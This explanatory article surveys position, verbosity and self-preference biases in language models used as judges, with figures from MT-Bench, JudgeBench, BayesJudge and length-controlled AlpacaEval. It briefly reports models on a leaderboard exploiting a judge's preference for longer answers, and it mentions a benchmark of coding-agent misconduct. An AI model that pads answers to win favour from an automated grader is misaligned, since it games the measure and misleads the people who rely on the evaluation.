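# Position, verbosity and self-preference biases in language models used as judges

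## What is a language model judge, and when is its verdict biased?

A language model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, used to grade text that usually comes from another language model. Companies and researchers use such judges to rank chatbots, produce feedback for training new models, and check how models behave in risky situations. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The study *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) describes such judges as standard for evaluating open-ended answers.

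A judge's verdict can also depend on things that have little to do with quality: the order in which two answers appear (position bias), their length (verbosity bias), and whether the judge wrote one of them (self-preference).

### What a judge receives and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic formats. In one of them, pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and returns A, B or a tie. The default prompt includes instructions to be impartial, to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, and not to let order or length influence the result. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as a letter.

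In one of their examples, the assistants had to work out what a shopper paid for five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B $295, but the right total is $280. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and chose B. It found the right total when the researchers gave it the question alone, so the answers in the prompt had evidently caused the mistake. Giving the judge a reference answer helps. In a small test on ten math questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand without seeing the two answers.

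In pointwise scoring, the judge receives a single answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. Scoring 20 models this way takes 20 calls per question, while comparing them all with each other means judging 190 pairs. Zheng and colleagues warned that a pointwise judge may miss small differences, and that absolute scores are likely to move more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. A judge can also pick an apparently clear winner between two answers that it scores almost the same, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls a "pairwise–pointwise gap".

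Rubric grading adds written criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), for instance, judges award exam points against defined criteria and levels and never compare two answers. This removes the problem of answer order, but the order of the score levels can still matter. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that picking a score from a list of described levels amounts to a multiple-choice question. In their experiments, the order of the levels shifted the scores, and some judges favored the first option while others favored the last.

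### Why people use judges, and where

The alternatives to a language model judge were poor. Zheng and colleagues observed that multiple-choice tests did not distinguish the chatbots that users liked from the base models they were built on. Older automatic metrics measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, but a request for a travel blog post has no reference text. Human graders can handle such requests, but they are slow and expensive (Zheng and colleagues paid theirs $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour). A judge model costs less and gives an explanation with each verdict.

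One early use of language model judges was to rank models on leaderboards. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, in which models answer 500 difficult user prompts and GPT-4 compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model.

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to train language models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, train a reward model to score answers accordingly, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Either people or a language model can choose the preferred answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge can also replace the reward model.

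Safety testers use judges where human experts are scarce. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used three models to check chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, on criteria such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Companies also use judges in live products to moderate content and arbitrate between AI agents, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026).

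### What counts as bias

A verdict is biased when it changes systematically with a feature that should not affect it. A verdict can also be wrong without being biased, if the judge lacks the knowledge to spot an error or if its verdict varies randomly from one try to the next.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add a second requirement. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and must also change its verdict when a small edit does. The second requirement matters because a judge that always declared a tie would meet the first perfectly.

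The word "systematically" also needs a measure. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send the judge each original prompt twice and the altered prompt once. They subtract the share of verdicts that change when the original prompt is repeated from the share that change when it is altered. If 12 of 100 verdicts change when the answers swap places and 4 of 100 change on repetition, the excess is 8 percentage points. They call the excess a bias only when the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points, a threshold they describe as a judgment call.

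Position bias is the clearest case because it can be detected without knowing which answer is better. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their content, so a judge that chose the Vicuna answer in one order should choose it in the other. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap.

Verbosity bias is hard to measure because a longer answer may deserve to win, for example if it covers a point that the other one misses. Researchers therefore have to lengthen an answer without adding content, or estimate how much length affects the verdict when quality is equal.

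Bias from authorship is even harder to detect, because a strong model that picks its own answers may be right. The ideal test would present the same answer in another model's style, but Zheng and colleagues could not easily rewrite an answer this way without changing its quality. One alternative is to look at cases where the judge's own answer is worse according to a reference label, meaning a verdict from people or from a checkable solution.

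### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues did much to popularize language model judges and includes early measurements of all three biases. Its first data source, MT-Bench, consists of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from writing to math. Six models answered them, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. The second, Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. After a month it had gathered about 30,000 votes, and the study used a sample of 3,000.

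On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 66% of the time when ties counted as a possible verdict, and two human voters agreed with each other 63% of the time. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed 81% of the time. Random verdicts would have produced 33% agreement with ties and 50% without them.

The higher pair of numbers supported the claim that a judge can match people, but it makes the judge look more reliable than it is. The researchers showed GPT-4 every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, so leaving out ties also leaves out the pairs on which order decided the outcome. In the Chatbot Arena data without ties, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, agreed with human votes 83% and 84% of the time, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, they agreed 54% and 53% of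 the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

The bias measurements for the same three judges looked like this:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Sided with whichever answer came first | Fooled by a padded list | Win rate it gave its own answers, compared with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% | 10% higher |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% | not higher |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% | 25% higher |

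To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked the judges to compare the two answers. This is a harsh test, since even people sometimes found the answers hard to tell apart. When GPT-4 instead compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. But it still showed position bias on some answers from different models. When it judged two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred whichever came first, and both times it explained that this answer was more detailed. So although explanations are part of the appeal of language model judges, they don't prove that the stated reason decided the verdict.

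To test for verbosity bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and inserted the rephrased copies before the originals. A five-item list became a ten-item list with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the difference between GPT-4 and the other two judges is too large to be due to chance.

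The evidence on self-preference was the weakest. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves more wins than human voters did, but they also gave some other models more wins than the voters did. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were not enough to determine whether the models had a self-preference bias.

### Four test sets

MT-Bench is still used to test judges, with its human votes as the reference labels. These labels record which answers people liked, which is a poor standard for difficult questions. As Tan and colleagues argue, crowdworkers short of time may prefer an answer because it sounds plausible or is longer, and a judge can then agree with them by making the same mistake.

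JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding. It includes only hard questions that GPT-4o, given several attempts, sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Both answers in a pair come from GPT-4o, so they are similar in style, and a judge cannot choose between them by recognizing its own writing. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 51% as a judge with a simple prompt, about the same as random guessing.

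LLMBar tests whether a judge detects that an answer has ignored the instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) assembled it in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* from 419 pairs in which only one answer does what the user asked. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the failing answer was designed to look attractive. Typically, a strong model answered a similar but different instruction, which produced polished text on the wrong task. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels, a much higher rate than human agreement on MT-Bench. GPT-4 with a simple prompt chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used LLMBar to measure bias and found flip rates between 12% and 15% for its strongest judges.

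RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, is the largest of the four, with 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning, and in many of them the rejected answer contains a specific fault, such as a bug in the code. Lambert and colleagues built it for reward models, but it works for judges too. It includes all 419 LLMBar pairs and 105 from MT-Bench, so its results are not fully independent of results on those two.

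### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items on which judge and reference label match, looks impressive even when luck explains much of it. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

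Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated both figures for 21 judges. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench. Its raw agreement was 0.849, its kappa 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance accounts for only part of it. With three possible verdicts (A, B and tie) in roughly equal use, $p_e$ is about one third, and the formula gives

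$$\frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.77.$$

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes and the kappa appears to include. A kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 0.67 with ties included. If so, ties explain about 18 points of the gap and the correction for chance about 16.

Human judges often disagree with one another too, so *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge's kappa with the kappa between human experts. If chance agreement is again one third, the 63% agreement among the human voters of 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. By this rough comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a kappa of 0.511, agrees with the voters at least as well as they agree with one another.

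Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when one label is rare, as violations often are in safety testing. If a judge and a human each flag violations in two of 100 test runs, with no overlap, they agree on 96 runs. Chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement, so kappa is −0.02. This happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of misconduct by coding agents. Its judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one type of violation and −0.01 on another that hardly ever occurred. A kappa near zero may therefore reflect how rare violations are more than how well the judge performs, and it is hard to interpret without the label counts.

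## How much does the order of the answers change the verdict?

In studies from 2026, swapping the order of two answers changed between 2% and 90% of a judge's verdicts, depending on the judge, the answers and the wording of the prompt. Researchers also use two different measures of position bias, and the same judge can look badly biased on one and fair on the other.

### Two measures of position bias

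The flip rate, defined earlier, looks at each pair separately. The other measure pools all verdicts from both orders and records how far the first answer's share of wins lies from one half:

$$\text{aggregate bias} = |P(\text{first wins}) - 0.5|$$

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and never declares a tie. On 70 pairs it picks the same answer both times, so each slot wins once per pair. On the other 30 it flips, choosing the first slot twice on 15 pairs and the second slot twice on 15. The first slot then wins 70 + 30 = 100 of the 200 verdicts. The flip rate is 30%, but the aggregate bias is zero. If all 30 flips had favored the first slot, it would have won 130 of the 200 verdicts, for an aggregate bias of 0.15.

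When there are no ties, the aggregate bias is half the difference between the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot in both orders and the share on which it picks the second slot in both orders. It therefore can't exceed half the flip rate. A low value means that neither slot gains much on average, which is reassuring for anyone who averages thousands of verdicts with the answers in random order, but it is little evidence that any single verdict would stay the same if the answers were swapped.

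*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists other names for these quantities. "Position consistency" is the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, "conflict rate" is the share on which it doesn't, and "preference fairness" measures how strongly the judge favors one position.

### Why close pairs flip most

A simple equation shows how quality and position combine. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a version of it to estimate the position bias of individual judges. Let $g$ be the amount by which the judge finds answer A better than answer B, and $b$ the advantage it gives to whichever answer comes first. Then

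$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = g + b \ \text{ when A comes first}, \qquad \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = g - b \ \text{ when B comes first.}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A winning. Zero means an even chance, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for A, and negative values favor B. A negative $b$ means the judge leans toward the second answer.

Averaging the two equations gives $g$, and half their difference gives $b$. Testing only one order gives only the sum of $g$ and $b$. For example, log-odds of 1 could come from a better answer and an unbiased judge, or from two equally good answers and a judge with a position term of 1.

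When a judge has $b = 1$ and the answers are equally good, whichever comes first wins 73% of the time. If A is much better, with $g = 3$, it wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second. If this judge always returned its more probable verdict, it would flip on every pair with a gap smaller than 1 and on no pair with a larger gap. The same bias can therefore produce a flip rate near zero on lopsided pairs and near 100% on close ones, so a flip rate depends on the set of pairs as well as the judge.

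Random variation also changes some verdicts when the answers are swapped. A judge with no position bias that picks at random between two equal answers changes its verdict on half of all swaps. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the changes that occur when they repeat a prompt without swapping the answers.

The largest test of how position bias relates to the closeness of the answers in quality supports the equation. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. They repeated prompts as well as swapping answers, and concluded that chance does not explain the position bias. The size of the bias varied considerably across judges and tasks, and depended strongly on the quality gap between the two answers but only weakly on the length of the texts in the prompt. GPT-4's 2023 results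 fit the same pattern, since its verdicts were far more consistent when the two answers came from models of very different strength.

### Twenty-one judges under the same conditions

Norman and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. All judges used the same comparison prompt at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. Where possible, the researchers also turned off or minimized the reasoning that many newer models produce before they answer, so the results don't show how these judges behave when they can reason at length.

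On MT-Bench, aggregate bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, so even models from the same company could differ widely. However, the two Gemini models ran under slightly different conditions, because Pro was allowed 128 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and Flash was allowed none.

The flip rates, which Norman and colleagues measured for a smaller group of judges, give a different ranking:

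| Judge | Aggregate bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.889 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
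| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B changed their verdicts about equally often when the order of the answers was swapped. MiniMax's aggregate bias was only a tenth as large because its changes mostly canceled out, while Qwen's mostly favored the same position.

Small differences in the aggregate bias column may reflect how often a judge declares ties. For Qwen 3 8B, the aggregate bias is slightly larger than the flip rate, which is impossible if every verdict names a winner. Ties probably explain this. If a tie counts as the first answer not winning, a judge that is unaffected by order but declares ties 10% of the time gets an aggregate bias of 0.05.

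The median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench. At first sight this is odd, since one answer in every JudgeBench pair is wrong. But $g$ in the equation is the gap as the judge perceives it, and when both answers are written in the same style, a judge that cannot solve the problem has little to go on except position. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct answer in only about two thirds of cases, and their flip rates tripled. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right about 96% of the time and flipped even less than on MT-Bench. (Whether more capable judges are less biased in general is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

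### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of all the judges and the worst aggregate bias. Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox". The explanation is that repeating a question with the answers in the same order cannot reveal an effect of order. A judge that always answers "A", for example, gives the same verdict on every repetition, but its flip rate is 100% because "A" stands for the other answer after each swap.

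Test–retest reliability shows how much of the flip rate could be noise. The table reports it as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If chance disagreement is between one half and two thirds, MiniMax M2.7's alpha of 0.888 means that roughly 6% or 7% of its verdicts change when the test is simply repeated. Random variation may account for over a third of its 18.1% flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B, the same calculation gives about one verdict in 200, so position explains nearly all of its flips.

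A very high flip rate can rule out chance even without repeated runs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports flip rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B on a sample of 1,120 pairs. A judge that ignored the order and picked at random among A, B and a tie would contradict itself on at most two thirds of pairs. Llama 3 8B exceeded that, so the order of the answers must have affected its verdicts.

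### Flip rates of 24% to 53% on news summaries

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested four judges on answers that were close in quality. Four language models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, and the researchers had each summary revised until it was about a tenth as long as its article. Pairing the summaries gave 1,200 comparisons. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose A or B. The researchers ran everything twice, once with the article above the two summaries and once below.

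In the table, "first twice" is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the first slot in both orders, and "second twice" is the share on which it chose the second slot in both orders. The flip rate is their sum, and the aggregate bias is half their difference.

| Judge | Article placed | First twice | Second twice | Flip rate | Aggregate bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | above | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 0.256 |
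| DeepSeek-V3.1 | below | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o-mini | above | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | below | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 0.128 |
| GPT-5-mini | above | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.019 |
| GPT-5-mini | below | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 0.159 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | above | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 0.067 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | below | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.005 |

In the last row, GPT-OSS-120B flipped its verdict on almost a quarter of the pairs, but the flips split so evenly between the two slots that its aggregate bias was close to zero.

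These flip rates are far above the median of 9% on MT-Bench. The choice of judges explains only part of the difference, because the two judges that appear in both studies also flipped more often here. GPT-OSS-120B flipped on 5.2% of MT-Bench pairs and 11.5% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with about 24% here. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 28% and 46% here.

Forced choice affects how the judges contradict themselves, but it cannot explain why they do so more often than on MT-Bench. Without a tie option, a judge that considers two summaries equal still has to name a winner, and may name the same slot each time. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to the same prompt, complete reversals became less common in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But many pairs now received a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. Norman and colleagues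 count such a change as a flip, and by that count disagreement between the orders rose in six of the eight combinations, to between 31% and 70%.

The most likely remaining reason is that the summaries in each pair are so close. Both summaries cover the same article at the same length, and competent models wrote them all. However, the pairs that flipped were barely more similar than the others, which fits this explanation less well. They averaged 0.876 on a standard measure of textual similarity, where 1 means identical, and the others averaged 0.868. Zarei and colleagues respond that nearly all the pairs are close, so similarity can predict little about which ones flip. Similar wording is also a poor guide to the quality gap, since two summaries can match almost word for word even if one gets a crucial number wrong.

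### Which answer benefits

Judges don't all favor the same position. Early results, such as those of Zheng and colleagues, suggested a preference for the first answer, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* noted that GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

In BayesJudge, Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, with a prompt that allowed only A, B, or C (for a tie) as output. All three leaned toward the summary shown second, but to very different degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one pair. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

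Zhang and colleagues also estimated a position term for each judge: about −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their term is half of $b$ in the equation above, so $b$ is about −4.7, −1.14 and −0.22. If two summaries were equally good and ties were excluded, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55%. The true effects may be larger, because when the researchers simulated a judge with a position term of 2.0, their method estimated only 1.40.

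Swapping the summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 of the 1,000 pairs, including changes to or from a tie. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the same model flipped on only 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs and 16.4% of JudgeBench pairs, which are unremarkable rates. Those tests used different material and prompts, and either could explain the discrepancy. The judge here also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to compare the summaries first, but a longer answer would not necessarily have helped. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning made extreme differences between the two orders more common in pairwise judging.

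The direction of GPT-4o-mini's position bias can change from one study to the next. It favored the second summary in BayesJudge and in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it leaned the other way, with the answer called A winning a majority of the 50 trials on 21 of 29 questions. However, the study uses A both for the answer shown first and for one of two fixed answers whose order it randomized between trials, so some of the lean may reflect a preference for those particular answers.

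The layout of the prompt can also reverse which position a judge favors. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when it came after. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B also switched, although GPT-OSS-120B's preference was tiny when the article came after. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which favored the farther summary when the article came before.

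Smaller changes to the prompt also matter. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal" when offered it (one of 1,200 pairs with the article above), but offering the option raised the first slot's share of its verdicts from 75.6% to 84.5%. A position term measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for the same judge with another prompt.

### Order effects in rubrics

Order also matters when a judge picks a score from a rubric. Xu and colleagues gave six open-weight judges five-point rubrics, presenting each rubric in ten orders so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time.

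When scoring a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose whichever score was listed first 27.8% of the time and whichever was listed last 16.8% of the time. Gemma-3-27B leaned the other way, choosing the first score 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. All the judges received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias here depended on the model.

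Coarser or finer scales did not remove the effect. For most judges, it was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. Raising the temperature made almost no difference.

When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues changed this order and found significant shifts in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, a criterion's average score moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, depending on its position in the list.

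These shifts can change which answer wins. The researchers ranked four candidate answers per question by their rubric scores, first using scores given with the levels in the usual order, then using scores averaged over the ten orders. The top candidate differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it differed on 21% to 38%, although that model had almost no overall preference for any place in the list. As with pairwise verdicts, effects that cancel out on average can still change individual results.

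### What causes position bias

One proposed cause is that language models process each word using only the words before it. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this skews attention toward early text, which would help the first answer. They also cite evidence that models make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long input than in the middle.

A second possible cause is that the model tends to output one label, such as "A", more than the other. It will then favor the first answer even if it gives both texts equal attention.

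The third explanation is that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which answer is better. Zarei and colleagues favor this explanation for their results.

Moving the article helps to test the first two causes. In both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts, the first summary came earlier and was labeled A, so a fixed preference for early text or for answering "A" should have favored it both times. Three of the four judges instead changed which summary they favored, so neither cause can be the main one for them. A more specific attention effect remains possible, such as one that favors the summary closer to the article. GPT-4o-mini, which leaned toward the second summary in both layouts, could have a habit of answering "B" or a preference for later text. Telling these two apart would require labeling the first summary B and the second A.

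Rubrics make it easier to separate the effect of position from a judge's general tendency to give particular scores, because the same score can appear anywhere in the list. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model with terms for the answer's content, this tendency, and position. Removing the position term made the fit significantly worse in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, so the tendency to give particular scores does not explain the bias. The list format doesn't explain it either, since the position effect grew by about a fifth when the researchers rewrote the list as ordinary prose.

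Flips are most common when the answers are close, as Shi and colleagues found, or when the problem is too hard for the judge. Both patterns support the fallback explanation. In one version of Zarei and colleagues' test, which asked for a written analysis first and allowed ties, GPT-5-mini completely reversed its verdict on 20.3% of pairs when judging how informative the summaries were, but on only 0.2% when judging coherence. Judges often called the summaries equally coherent, but to judge informativeness they had to weigh which facts each summary had kept.

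This evidence is not decisive, because the simple equation predicts the same pattern without any fallback. A judge with a constant position term also flips mostly on close pairs, because the term can outweigh the quality gap only when the gap is small. To show that judges fall back on position when they are unsure, researchers would have to find that the term grows as the gap shrinks. The fallback explanation also fits Claude Haiku 4.5 poorly. The prompt in BayesJudge let it declare a tie when it could not decide, but it still chose whichever summary came second, in both orders, on 79% of the pairs. Even where judges fall back on position, something else must determine which slot they choose.

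## Do judges prefer longer answers because they are longer?

Some judges do prefer longer answers because they are longer, but the strength of the preference varies widely, and much of the evidence can't separate length from content. A longer answer may win because it is better, so a raw correlation between length and winning is weak evidence of bias.

In an extreme case, *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of outputs of different quality, such as an excellent one and an intermediate one, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases. Always picking the longer output would have beaten the participants, who chose the better one only 66.9% of the time. On data like these, any good judge would seem to have a strong preference for length.

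### Ways to separate length from content

One test is to pad an answer without adding content, as Zheng and colleagues did with their repeated lists. A judge that often picks the padded version has a verbosity bias. It is hard to write padding that adds nothing, since a longer explanation of the same facts can be clearer.

Removing content from a good answer tests for the opposite mistake, favoring brevity too much. If half of the answer is missing, the judge should prefer the full version. This test can't reveal a verbosity bias on its own, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would pass it.

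Regression leaves the answers unchanged. Researchers take many existing verdicts, estimate how an answer's chance of winning changes with the difference in length, and predict what the verdicts would have been if the answers had been equally long. This takes little compute, but the estimated effect of length also includes the effects of anything that tends to come with it, such as extra facts or tidier formatting.

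A test set can also be built so that correct and incorrect answers have about the same average length. Tan and colleagues report that correct answers in JudgeBench average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561. A judge therefore can't raise its score by favoring length, although one answer in any given pair may still be longer. *JudgmentBench* instead had twelve people return to judge new versions of pairs they had seen before, rewritten so that the better output was now the shorter one. But rewriting a text to hit a word count can also change its quality, so even this comparison does not isolate length.

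### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction for length uses regression to adjust scores on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge, and a model's win rate was the average probability the judge gave to its answer being the better one. The original version randomized the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data its developers analyzed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that this let models on the leaderboard exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

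They fitted the following equation to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\big(\Delta / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The logistic function turns log-odds into a probability. The first term is the general difference in strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the second term, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi_m$ is the weight of length in this model's results. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains little from further words. The third term allows for the difficulty of each instruction $x$.

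To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if the two answers were equally long, and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. Suppose that for one instruction the other two terms sum to −0.5, $\phi_m$ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the model's predicted chance of winning is 56%. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to 38%.

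The researchers tested the correction by telling models to "Answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as they could while still giving the necessary information. The table shows the win rates in percent:

| Model | Concise: original | Concise: corrected | Standard: original | Standard: corrected | Verbose: original | Verbose: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
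| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Before the correction, telling GPT-4 Turbo to be verbose raised its win rate against its own standard answers by 14.3 points. After the correction, the gain was 1.6 points. Claude 2.1's gain shrank only from 8.7 points to 5.0, and Alpaca 7B's grew slightly. A gain that remains after the correction isn't necessarily due to bias, since a more detailed answer can be better. The correction may also remove credit that a longer answer deserved, because the equation has no term for how much useful content an answer contains.

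Dubois and colleagues therefore also checked the corrected ranking against human votes. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than the Arena voters did. The corrected ranking may still have some length bias, because the voters may like long answers too.

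A developer could try to exploit the correction by deliberately cutting short the answers to questions that a model handles badly. The losses would then coincide with short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length and raise the model's corrected score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ close to zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

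### Padded and truncated answers

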